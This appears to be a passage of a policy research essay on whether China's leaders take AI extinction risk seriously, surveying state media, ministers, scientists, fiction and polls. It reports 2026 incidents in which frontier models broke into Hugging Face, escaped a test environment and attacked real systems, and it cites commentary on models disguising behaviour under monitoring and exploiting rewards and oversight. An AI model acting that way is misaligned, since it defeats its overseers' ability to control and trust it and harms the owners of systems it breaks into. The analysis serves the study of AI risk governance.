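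Other state media highlighted a Chinese model's role in investigating the attack. Hugging Face's engineers had first tried to analyse it with closed American models, but those models' safety restrictions hindered the work, so they turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Wu (2026) reported this on July 23 in *OpenAI admits AI model hacked Hugging Face, Chinese open-source AI helped investigate*. In August, a state radio item, 环球资讯广播's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”* (2026), carried an interview in which Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, opposed a possible American ban on Chinese models. He said his company had used a version of GLM-5.2 modified and redistributed by the American chipmaker Nvidia.

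Three days later *People's Daily* printed a signed commentary, Meng Fanzhe's *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026), which compares AI to a horse that can run a thousand li in a day. Meng concludes from the incident that governance has not kept up with the technology, then argues that open models make AI safer because risks are harder to hide when more people can see the code. That argument works for ordinary software flaws but not for a model that is dangerous in itself, since nobody can recall the copies. Meng doesn't address this problem, which suggests little concern that such a model might one day kill everyone.

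The most careful Chinese account of the incidents is 新华每日电讯's *AI越界警示* (2026), an October article for a Xinhua newspaper by Hu Naying, a researcher at the industry ministry's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Hu writes that the incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, still less that it is conscious. Some of the tests were run without protections that the public versions have. But Hu thinks that the gap between what models can do and what restrains them is now visible, and that governments have limited time to act before the risks spread widely. When the institute tried to reproduce the behaviour, some frontier models, under particular conditions, exceeded their authority and attacked real systems.

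Hu attributes the failures to training that rewards finishing a task more than staying within its limits, weak isolation of test environments, and monitoring that checks only final answers. Hu does not blame the American system, and concedes that Chinese methods for testing highly autonomous models still need work. Hu proposes incident reporting, independent tests of such models before release, clear responsibility for high-risk training and testing, and joint evaluations with other countries. This is a level 2 response from someone who regards loss of control as an engineering problem.

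### The warnings from Anthropic and the reply

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. The same day the American news outlet Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the *People's Daily* group, relayed this to Chinese readers. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, by David Cowhig, a translator of Chinese documents, includes an extract from the Global Times coverage. The extract is neutral in tone and includes both the prediction and the researchers' qualification that they were not describing an imminent threat.

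Four days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models to give time to manage the risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, and to crack down on distillation, the training of one company's model on the outputs of another's.

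In an editorial quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The editorial did not deny that people could lose control of AI, but said that excluding China from innovation would itself increase the "risks of loss of control". Global Times had earlier reported a prediction of human extinction calmly and turned hostile only when a call for a slowdown came with a call for chip controls, which suggests that it objected mainly to the chip controls. However, news reports are usually calmer than editorials, which may explain part of the difference in tone.

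The government's own reply was milder. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said AI should serve the welfare of all humanity and that stoking fear, confrontation and ruthless competition would harm AI governance. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) summarized this as an accusation of fearmongering.

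*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports a harsher official statement from the same day, in which the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States sought technological hegemony. But ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarises the same Global Times coverage, presents the statement as an answer to American accusations of distillation, so the ministry may not have been talking about Amodei.

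Global Times also asked Chinese experts for comment, and their main charge is the title of its article, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, made the best argument. Amodei accepts that slowing AI down will eventually require China's cooperation, but meanwhile wants to slow China down and widen the American lead, which Xiang considered a contradiction. It needn't be one, because somebody who fears both AI and the Chinese government could want an American lead so that American companies can slow down without losing it. Still, it is understandable that the combination didn't persuade anyone in Beijing.

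Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks that Chinese analysts often miss this kind of conviction. They read the same posts and papers as American analysts, but look for the motive in balance sheets and polls and expect to find a coordinated plan against China. When she explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese acquaintance who had spent years around the AI industry, he found it almost too simple to believe. The suspicion also predates the September warnings. In May Anthropic published a policy paper recommending tougher measures to slow Chinese AI, and by June Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had attacked the company for recommending them instead of calling for dialogue.

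Donald Trump made the warnings easier to dismiss on September 14, when he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns and said that "whoever wins AI wins". An official in Beijing could reasonably doubt a warning that the American president rejected. Trump and Xi were due to meet ten days later, so even if the Chinese government was privately afraid, it might have hidden its fear to avoid looking like the side that needed an agreement.

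### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in the CAC's magazine on September 13, the day after Amodei's essay. Chen's essay is better evidence of what his ministry already thought than of how it reacted to Amodei, because a minister's essay takes longer than a day to write and clear. A Bloomberg report, carried in Ukrainian by Internet UA, found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing, though some readers linked the two essays.

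The financial news site JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives all six risks in Chen's order:

| Order | Risk | Where Chen sees the danger coming from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security: fake videos, AI-written text and automated accounts spread rumours and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" |
| 2 | Cyberattacks: AI finds flaws and links them into attacks quickly and cheaply, which endangers critical infrastructure | Certain countries and organisations, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the landmarks |
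| 3 | Espionage and leaks of data | Foreign intelligence services, Chinese users of foreign AI, insecure open-source agents |
| 4 | Monopoly: export controls, industry standards and closed models hold other countries back | Countries that lead in AI |
| 5 | Disruption of social governance: opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability | Flawed systems, misuse of data, and laws that lag behind |
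| 6 | A new form of warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Whoever has the better military algorithms |

Chen puts regime security first and attacks on Chinese infrastructure second. Any security minister would start with regime security, because China's national security doctrine puts political security above everything else. The second concern is more revealing, because Chen names two American products in a passage about a serious danger to Chinese infrastructure.

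None of the six is loss of control. People or states do the harm in most of them, and the systems in the fifth are faulty or opaque but not out of control. In the part of the essay that Cowhig translates in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and wants the state to treat it as a strategic industry. His remedies, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), include a platform for monitoring and early warning, stronger security reviews, faster legislation and more research on chips and basic software. That English-language report does not name the two American models. The editors may have been saving space, or they may have preferred not to name American companies to foreign readers eight days before the summit.

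Chen's list is only one agency's view. On September 1, Wang Lihong, an official at the CAC, had named five risks at a press conference, according to 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The second was that leaps in models' abilities were overturning traditional ideas of security and that an "extreme" risk of loss of control was appearing. The last was technological hegemony. The lists probably differ because each agency sees the part of the problem that it would have to deal with.

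### Dangerous, careless or insincere

Headlines about these weeks tended to say that Beijing was alarmed, or that it was dismissive, or, like Rao's, both. The confusion comes from running together three judgements about America:

- **American models are dangerous as weapons.** Chen's passage on cyberattacks makes this judgement.
- **American firms are careless.** Zhong comes close to it, though the article blames American policy more than any company.
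- **American warnings are insincere.** This was the position of the Global Times editors and of the experts they asked.

Someone can hold any of these without the others, and they call for different policies. A weapon frightens its target because it does what its owner wants, so Chen's worry about Claude Mythos would remain, and might grow, if Anthropic had perfect control over it. The natural response to that worry is to strengthen China's defences and build something similar, which speeds up the race. A government might go further and sabotage a weapon it feared, but that would be ordinary military rivalry and would not show that it feared extinction.

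Judging American firms to be careless comes closer to level 4, but only someone who expects the next accident to be irreversible has a reason to stop the developers rather than just regulate them.

Suspicion of American warnings makes level 4 less likely, because much of the evidence that American laboratories are taking terrible risks comes from people who work there. Bayes' rule can illustrate the effect, again with invented numbers. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 10% chance that American developers are close to building something nobody can control. If the official trusts the developers, and thinks they would issue such warnings with probability 0.8 if the danger were close and 0.2 if it were not, the warnings raise the estimate to about 31%. If the official thinks they would probably issue them anyway, to hobble Chinese competitors, the 0.2 might become 0.7, and the estimate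 would rise only to about 11%. Someone who thinks Amodei doesn't believe his own warning also has little reason to think that stopping Anthropic is urgent, and would more naturally try to catch up with it.

But commercial motives explain Amodei's essay better than they explain Coxon's decision to give up his job and accuse his employer. An official can believe both that Amodei wants to hold China back and that his models are dangerous. The break-ins are evidence regardless of anyone's sincerity, especially now that a Chinese state institute has seen similar behaviour in its own tests. If Beijing ever reaches level 4, I expect incidents like these to persuade it before any American essay does.

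Anthropic's next step was harder to explain as a manoeuvre against China. On November 24 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Unlike publishing an essay, the delay held back the company's own work. A suspicious reader could still object that six weeks is short, that smaller-scale research continues and that, by Amodei's account, no incident had prompted the decision.

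On December 1, *People's Daily* published Zhang Hongshi's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), an article on safe and controllable AI by the head of a provincial academy of social sciences. It appeared within a day of the announcement but does not mention the delay, and Zhang almost certainly wrote it beforehand. The article is more useful as a guide to Xi's vocabulary than as a reaction to the delay. Zhang lists loss of control, along with malicious use, among the secondary risks of AI, and gives hallucinations and misuse of data as examples of inherent and application risks. Since at least one author in the Party's main newspaper classifies loss of control as a secondary risk, Xi's phrase "inherent risks" is weaker evidence of a worry about rogue AI than it seemed.

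### What a level 4 response would look like

Amodei's September essay was a fair test of level 4 because it proposed both an American slowdown, which a frightened Chinese government should want, and chip controls, which any Chinese government would oppose. A government at level 4 would have good reason to welcome the slowdown, ask Washington to make it binding, and attack only the controls. The Global Times editors treated the slowdown as a cover for the controls. They do not speak for the Standing Committee, though, and Xi was more accommodating. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control, and that their summit produced a channel for reporting incidents.

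A statement by Xi or another member of the Standing Committee, or a *People's Daily* editorial, would be clearer evidence if it named a particular American project as a threat to human survival. It would be stronger still if it came with a demand, such as ending a training run or admitting inspectors, and a warning of what China would do if the Americans refused. None of the official reactions described here contains such a demand.

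Beijing's response to the next serious incident would be another test of how seriously it takes extinction risk. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Chinese commentators drew lessons about governance and praised Chinese open models. A government at level 4 would more likely treat a similar escape as an offence against every other country, protest formally, and demand to know what the model was and whether any copies survived. It could make the protest much more credible by also offering to halt its own most comparable work.

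## What Chinese scientists, think tanks and company leaders say, and whether leaders listen

No member of the Politburo Standing Committee is an AI researcher, so their views on extinction risk depend partly on which experts they hear from. Several of China's most honoured scientists have said publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. Researchers at state institutes more often treat loss of control as a problem for engineers and regulators, and some company heads want to develop AI faster.

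### Scientists who warn of extinction

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and called for attention to existential risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) mentions that Xi has sent Yao a public letter of praise. The letter praised Yao's scientific work, so it is not evidence that Xi shares his fears.

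Zeng Yi, who argued for slowing down in *People's Daily* in January 2026, has given the same warning for years. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that there was both a short-term and a long-term risk of AI replacing humankind and causing its extinction. He has also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, as well as a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

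On July 4, 2026, Zeng repeated the warning almost word for word at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, and the Chinese news site Guancha used it as the headline of its article, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). He said that nobody can build an AI system that is mathematically certain to be safe, so people should never let one make their decisions for them. On this view, people lose control mainly by giving up responsibility, beginning with AI agents that act on their behalf, rather than through a machine seizing power.

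Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, is more measured. He co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". He has also signed two of the three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts that Yao helps to convene. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua, argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust to address the existential risks of AI.

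Yao, Xue and Xiao all work at Tsinghua, and Yao, Xue and Zeng have leading roles in the same association, so the four are better treated as one network than as independent sources. They rarely say when the danger will arrive. Zeng's remark about the short term comes closest to level 3, the belief that extinction is plausible within years, but in the same briefing he said it might take decades to give a superintelligence practical reasons to protect people.

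Research on AI safety has spread well beyond this network. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes and tracks such research, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months to May 2024. The number reached about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to Concordia's July 2026 report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia's database shows a rise from a couple of papers a month in 2023, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Concordia also identified 28 key research groups, up from 11 in 2024, and 20 of the 28 are at universities.

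These counts are good evidence that Chinese scientists take AI safety seriously as a research subject. They are weaker evidence that those scientists take extinction risk seriously, because safety research covers misuse in biology and chemistry as well as loss of control, and someone can write a paper on making a model forget dangerous knowledge without having any view on human extinction. The counts also don't measure funding. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

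### Doubters in companies and institutes

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, spoke to reporters on September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), he said American developers had so much computing power that they might perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers could not. He said Chinese developers might therefore need to speed up until they could perceive it too.

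Like the Americans, Xu accepts that risk grows with capability, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about what to do. His position would be reasonable if early accidents were small and people could learn from them, but if loss of control is irreversible, a developer who waits to feel the risk may find out too late. Xu also has a commercial interest in speed, because Huawei is the main domestic supplier of the equipment Chinese companies need to train advanced models. He said the same day that Huawei couldn't make enough to meet demand.

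His claim about Chinese models was already doubtful, because Kimi K3 had got around the limits of a British test environment the month before. Concordia AI runs a platform that evaluates models. An August post in its *AI Safety in China* reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May, Concordia had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

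Other company leaders talk openly about AI that improves itself, which is the starting point of an intelligence explosion. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". He suspects that Chinese companies now expect AI to match people at most work but not to go far beyond them. That would explain why they discuss self-improvement as a product plan. But American companies pursue self-improvement too, and some of their leaders fear it, so the pursuit alone is poor evidence of how worried a company's leaders are.

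Chinese companies have also made safety promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu and foreign developers pledged to publish risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures. MiniMax and 01.AI, two other Chinese developers, signed later. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed domestic commitments from an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry.

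Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes the think-tank report that most clearly ranks the risk low. A major state-affiliated institute acknowledged in the report that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could escape control, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The institute was probably the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, whose November 2025 safety report the newsletter ChinAI translated in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If so, the academy's tone changed within a year. Hu Naying, who works there, wrote in October 2026 that governments had limited time to act.

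Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a cybersecurity centre of the industry ministry, accepted much of the technical case for worry in a *Guangming Daily* essay in November 2026, but did not mention extinction. The essay, *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (Fan, 2026), is about what kind of AGI people need. Fan writes that models may disguise their behaviour when they can tell they are being monitored, and that a model that learns to exploit flaws in its training rewards may go on to exploit the oversight itself. Fan therefore distrusts safety rules added from outside and wants society to reject any AGI that people cannot control after deployment. The harms Fan then describes are untraceable errors, manipulation of people's judgement and a polluted supply of information. Judging AGI by whether people can control it after deployment would also be too late to prevent some accidents, since one of the models that broke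 into Hugging Face was an unreleased model in a test.

Jiang Yuhao, writing in a Chinese policy journal, doubts that current AI is powerful enough to matter so much. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises the argument that heavy spending on AI has not raised productivity much outside the information technology sector, and that today's models handle only explicit and highly repetitive work. The productivity figures are more relevant to whether AI is a good investment than to whether it could cause extinction, because a system could be very good at breaking into computers long before it had changed how farms and factories work.

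Some Chinese sceptics are reassured more by their faith in the state than by doubts about the technology. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report carried by Singapore's The Straits Times, Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. These powers give the government some reason to feel safer than others. But it could not shut down a copy running abroad, and a system capable of threatening everyone would probably try to make such copies before it was stopped.

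### How advice reaches the leadership

Singer and colleagues describe academics in China as main channels for policy ideas, and often as advisers to senior leaders. Some advise the government through expert committees. Xue chaired the science ministry's advisory committee on AI governance, on which Zeng also sits, when it published a set of ethical norms for AI in 2021. Experts also write technical standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the second version of the official AI safety framework sets out how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. Legal scholars publish their own drafts of AI laws in the hope that legislators will borrow from them. Three groups had done so by 2026, most recently one at Nanjing University, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent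 threats*.

A lecture to the Politburo is the most direct way to reach the leaders, but few experts give one. The lecturer in April 2025 was a computer vision specialist, not one of the scientists who warn of extinction. Universities, state institutes and news agencies also send confidential reports to officials. Outsiders do not see these reports, so they cannot tell whether the leaders read more warnings from people like Yao or more reassurances from others.

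Unofficial dialogues bring foreign ideas into China. Concordia counted eight on AI between Chinese and Western participants from 2022 to May 2024. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, runs the centre at Tsinghua that has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026 and briefed its staff. Chinese participants can report what they hear to officials at home, though how often they do so is not public.

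Because of these channels, China's leaders have very likely heard the argument that AI could cause extinction. That doesn't mean they are likely to accept it, because doubters use the same channels. An industry ministry institute that calls loss of control a medium-to-low priority is at least as well placed to brief the minister as a Tsinghua professor.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

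The body that the warning scientists built for themselves is the best test of their influence. When Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, some leading Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then bid to become the national institute, and people set up websites claiming to represent it.

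Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The association settled the contest by including most of the competitors. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. One of these bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI safety, and Singer and colleagues think it may be there to represent the development side.

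Yao, Xue and Zeng are among the association's leaders, and its address and phone number are at Tsinghua. Fu does not appear on its website but has championed it in public. In an article in the *South China Morning Post* that month, she wrote that the government had supported its founding. She also defended open-source models against the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns that releasing very capable ones could be catastrophic. Fu argued that people can find problems more easily in systems they can inspect. Her position matches the interests of Chinese companies, which lead the world in open models.

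The association lacks most of what makes Britain's institute useful. When Singer and colleagues studied it in June 2025, it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. The association did not test models itself, although some of its members did, and there was no sign that it could order a company to delay or change a model. Its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

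Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts are sincerely worried, but that the government probably backed them mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The association's design supports this view, because a body with an English website and no power over Chinese developers can easily meet foreigners but can do little to prevent a catastrophe at home. Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of the association's influence. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Premier Li Qiang opened that conference and called for a global framework for governing AI. Three months later, in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) still saw obstacles to the association gaining the influence it sought.

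### MIRI's list of promising signals

Many readers outside China encounter these scientists through collections of quotations. The most thorough recent one is MIRI's memo on promising signals from China, which appeared in July 2026 with 12 items and had 13 by October 13. MIRI says it compiled the statements to show a desire to coordinate on AI. In the later version, it dropped its overstated summary of Xi's Shanghai speech, corrected the association's founding date, and added a passage from the third version of the safety framework, which China's main AI standards body issued in September. The framework says that AI shows a trend towards recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might exceed human anticipation and control.

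The list combines two groups who say different things. Eight items quote Chinese leaders, diplomats and official bodies, or describe agreements that China joined. The passages MIRI quotes from these eight cover control, cooperation and sometimes danger, but none mentions extinction or existential risk. The strongest statement from a Standing Committee member is Ding Xuexiang's remark at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would bring a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. The other five items come from the association and its circle of academics, and four of them mention existential risk or human survival. Zeng appears in four of the five. A quick reader could easily think that the officials had mentioned existential risk too.

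MIRI also leaves out statements that point the other way. The October version has nothing from company leaders, although Xu had spoken in September. It omits Chen Yixin's list of risks, which does not include loss of control, and the state institute's low ranking of that risk. It also omits the foreign ministry's response to Amodei, which *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) summarises as dismissing his proposal as "fearmongering", and Xinhua's late August article *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), which described Chinese models as safe and blamed Western criticism on "strategic anxiety". MIRI must still have been looking when these appeared, because the framework it added dates from September.

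None of this makes the quotations false, and the selection suits MIRI's purpose. To persuade an American official that talks with China are worth trying, MIRI only needs to show that some important Chinese people want them. But the list cannot show how common such views are. Suppose Chinese leaders and experts made 300 public remarks about AI risk in a year. A collector who wanted 13 hopeful ones could find them whether 15 or 150 of the 300 were hopeful.

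A fair sample would start with a list of people chosen before anyone looked at what they had said. It might include every member of the Politburo, the national committee on AI governance, the directors of the main state institutes and the heads of the ten largest AI developers. Researchers would collect everything these people said about AI over a set period and record how many never mentioned loss of control or extinction. They would separate remarks to foreigners from remarks to Chinese audiences and count repeated remarks once. The people grading the remarks would not know who had made them, since they might otherwise read more alarm into a sentence from Xi than into the same sentence from a provincial official. I don't know of any study that has done this.

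### Expert wording in official texts

The best example of expert wording that later appeared in leadership texts comes from the committee that Xue chaired. Its 2021 norms called for ensuring that AI is always under human control, and Xi's 2023 governance initiative and his Shanghai speech used the same phrase. The example is limited because the committee belonged to a ministry, which made the phrase semi-official from the start. The wording is also simple enough that two drafters could have written it separately, and no public record shows that Xi's speechwriters took it from the norms.

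The association's Paris documents are a weaker case of influence. Singer and colleagues say only that Xi's speech to the Politburo two months later suggests the group may be influencing the leadership. The English text asks for early-warning thresholds, but the Chinese text asks only for early warning, which is closer to what Xi said. If his drafters borrowed from the association, they kept the administrative remedy but left out the existential risks that prompted it.

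In July 2023, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared AI to a runaway horse and said that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. MIRI was looking for strong statements and quotes nothing from him about extinction, so he probably didn't mention it.

Experts also borrow wording from leaders. In 2019 Fu led work on a set of principles that included making AI safe and controllable, a few months after the Politburo used almost the same words. Scientists have good reason to phrase warnings in the leaders' language, because it is safer and leaders are more likely to listen. So a shared phrase is weak evidence that an expert influenced leaders, unless the expert used it first.

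The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 may break the pattern of leaving extinction out. Its claim that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution resembles the September framework's passage on self-improvement, and its warning about goals that differ from human ones resembles what Zeng told *People's Daily* in January. Experts had warned of a threat to human survival for years, so they are the most likely source of the idea, but the essay's author remains unidentified.

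Yao and Zeng's views are therefore weak evidence of what China's leaders believe. Some Chinese scientists were worrying about catastrophic AI risks by the late 2010s, well before Xi spoke of losing control, and they would probably be just as worried under leaders who ignored them. How the leaders treat these scientists is better evidence. So far the leaders have let them speak, put some of them on committees and supported an association that represents China abroad. This fits level 2, the belief that loss of control is possible some day. Leaders at level 3 could easily do more, for example by inviting Yao to lecture the Politburo on extinction or giving the association a budget and the power to test Chinese models before release.

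## What Chinese fiction, media and public opinion can and cannot show

Outsiders sometimes look to Chinese culture for what official texts leave out. Some conclude that a country so keen on technology can't be taking extinction risk seriously. Others conclude that China's leaders learn from the country's most famous science fiction to destroy a rival before the rival destroys them.

Culture could be evidence about China's leaders in two ways. They might share the ideas in popular books and films, or they might respond to public feeling whatever they think themselves. The second is plausible even without competitive elections, because the government watches public opinion closely and fears unrest. But either link between the culture and the seven men on the Standing Committee still has to be proved.

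### The novels and the film

Callahan (2023) argues in *China's Global Strategy as Science Fiction* that science fiction is now the best guide to China's global strategy. He says speeches, statistics and surveys were good guides to Chinese politics in the 2000s, but Xi has since severely restricted independent thought. However, the same restrictions apply to novelists. Liu Cixin, whose work Callahan relies on most, also published his *Three-Body* trilogy between 2006 and 2010, before Xi took power. The books therefore cannot be a product of Xi's strategy, although they may have influenced him.

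The trilogy is about a war between Earth and Trisolaris, a planet with three suns and an unstable orbit. In the second volume a sociologist, Luo Ji, works out why the universe seems silent. He assumes that every civilisation wants above all to survive, and that civilisations keep expanding while the amount of matter stays the same. He then adds two further ideas:

- **The chain of suspicion.** One civilisation cannot tell whether another is benevolent, or whether the other thinks it is benevolent, and so on without end.
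- **The technological explosion.** A weak civilisation can leap ahead in a short time, so a neighbour that is harmless today may be deadly by the time anyone checks again.

Luo concludes that the universe is a dark forest full of armed hunters, and that the safest course for each is to hide and to shoot at any sign of life. The Trisolarans have already sabotaged the particle accelerators that physicists depend on, because their fleet needs more than four centuries to reach Earth and they fear that human science will have overtaken them by then. This episode is closer to AI than the dark forest is, because one side cripples another's research for fear of where it might lead.

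*The Wandering Earth 2* (2023), a film based on another Liu story, deals with AI directly. The Sun is about to destroy the Earth, and governments build thousands of giant engines to push the planet to another star. Late in the film MOSS, a quantum computer that helps run the project, says it caused several of the earlier disasters. It has calculated that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity. A state-owned company helped produce the film, and it was one of the biggest hits of its year. Chinese audiences are therefore familiar with the idea of a machine that turns a protective goal against the people it was meant to protect, and the idea is not taboo.

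No senior official is known to have cited the novels or the film in a discussion of AI risk. Such a reference could easily have gone unnoticed, since phrases like "dark forest law" are now common in Chinese business and policy talk. The European Review of Books' *The Chinese Communist Party embraces the sci-fi hit The Three Body Problem* reports that *Qiushi* has cited the trilogy, but to illustrate how to win power through narrative. An official who mentioned the dark forest might not mean war. Ken Liu, who translated two of the volumes, told China Daily that commentators had compared the dark forest to the ruthless competition among Chinese technology companies.

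### What the surveys asked

The Chinese public is among the most enthusiastic in the world about AI. In the newest large survey, Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of respondents in China were excited about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on earlier Ipsos rounds, reports that Chinese optimism rose nine percentage points from 2022 to 2025. *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, cites a KPMG survey that also found the Chinese public more positive about AI than the American public. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) and Corvino and Li's (2024) poll of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, published in *Survey*, asked about danger.

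| Survey | Respondents | Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos 2025, in Stanford HAI | Adults in 30 countries | Do AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks? | Over 85% yes | Under 45% yes |
| KPMG 2025, in The Star | 47 countries | Do its benefits outweigh its risks? | 69% yes | 35% yes |
| GlobeScan, July–August 2025 | 31,960 people online in 33 markets | How serious a global problem are "the dangers of artificial intelligence"? | Gen Z far less anxious | Gen Z among the most anxious |
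| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | 1,028 students at two universities | Could AI pose an extinction-level threat? | 17% agree, 64% disagree | Not asked |

The first two questions have little to do with extinction. A person can find AI useful every day and still think there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone, as some of the people who build it do. GlobeScan's question is more relevant, but respondents could have taken "dangers" to mean fraud or unemployment.

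Only the student poll covered extinction, and its results varied considerably with the question. Misaligned AI came last when students ranked possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But American adults had also put AI last in a near-identical poll, so the ranking isn't evidence that Chinese students are unusually calm about AI. When the students ranked only the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance. About 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it.

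An American poll with similar wording found that 44% of adults thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. This suggests a real difference, but the comparison is less exact than the two figures imply. Corvino and Li say students were asked how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the human race, but report the answers as agreement or disagreement. Worry is different from belief, and neither shows when students expect the threat, so even the 17% can't be placed at level 3.

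As an illustration, if the seven members of the Standing Committee thought like seven of these students picked at random, at least one would probably agree that AI could threaten extinction, but the chance of a majority agreeing would be only about 2%. The leaders are much older than the students, have advisers, and have now seen the incidents of 2026, which happened more than two years after the poll.

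### Who answers, and what they feel free to say

Online panels in China tend to reach people who are more urban, better educated and richer than the general population. These are also the people most likely to have gained from new technology. The students are an even narrower group, though many future officials will come from their universities.

Respondents may also give the answer that seems safe. The student poll was anonymous, but participants submitted their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that they could not easily control for fear of the authorities. The state promotes AI, so any such fear would probably push answers towards optimism. Censorship can also make honest answers more optimistic, because people who hear less about accidents have less reason to worry. The Star reports that after crashes involving self-driving cars drew wide attention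 online, censors removed posts about them, and state outlets compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement.

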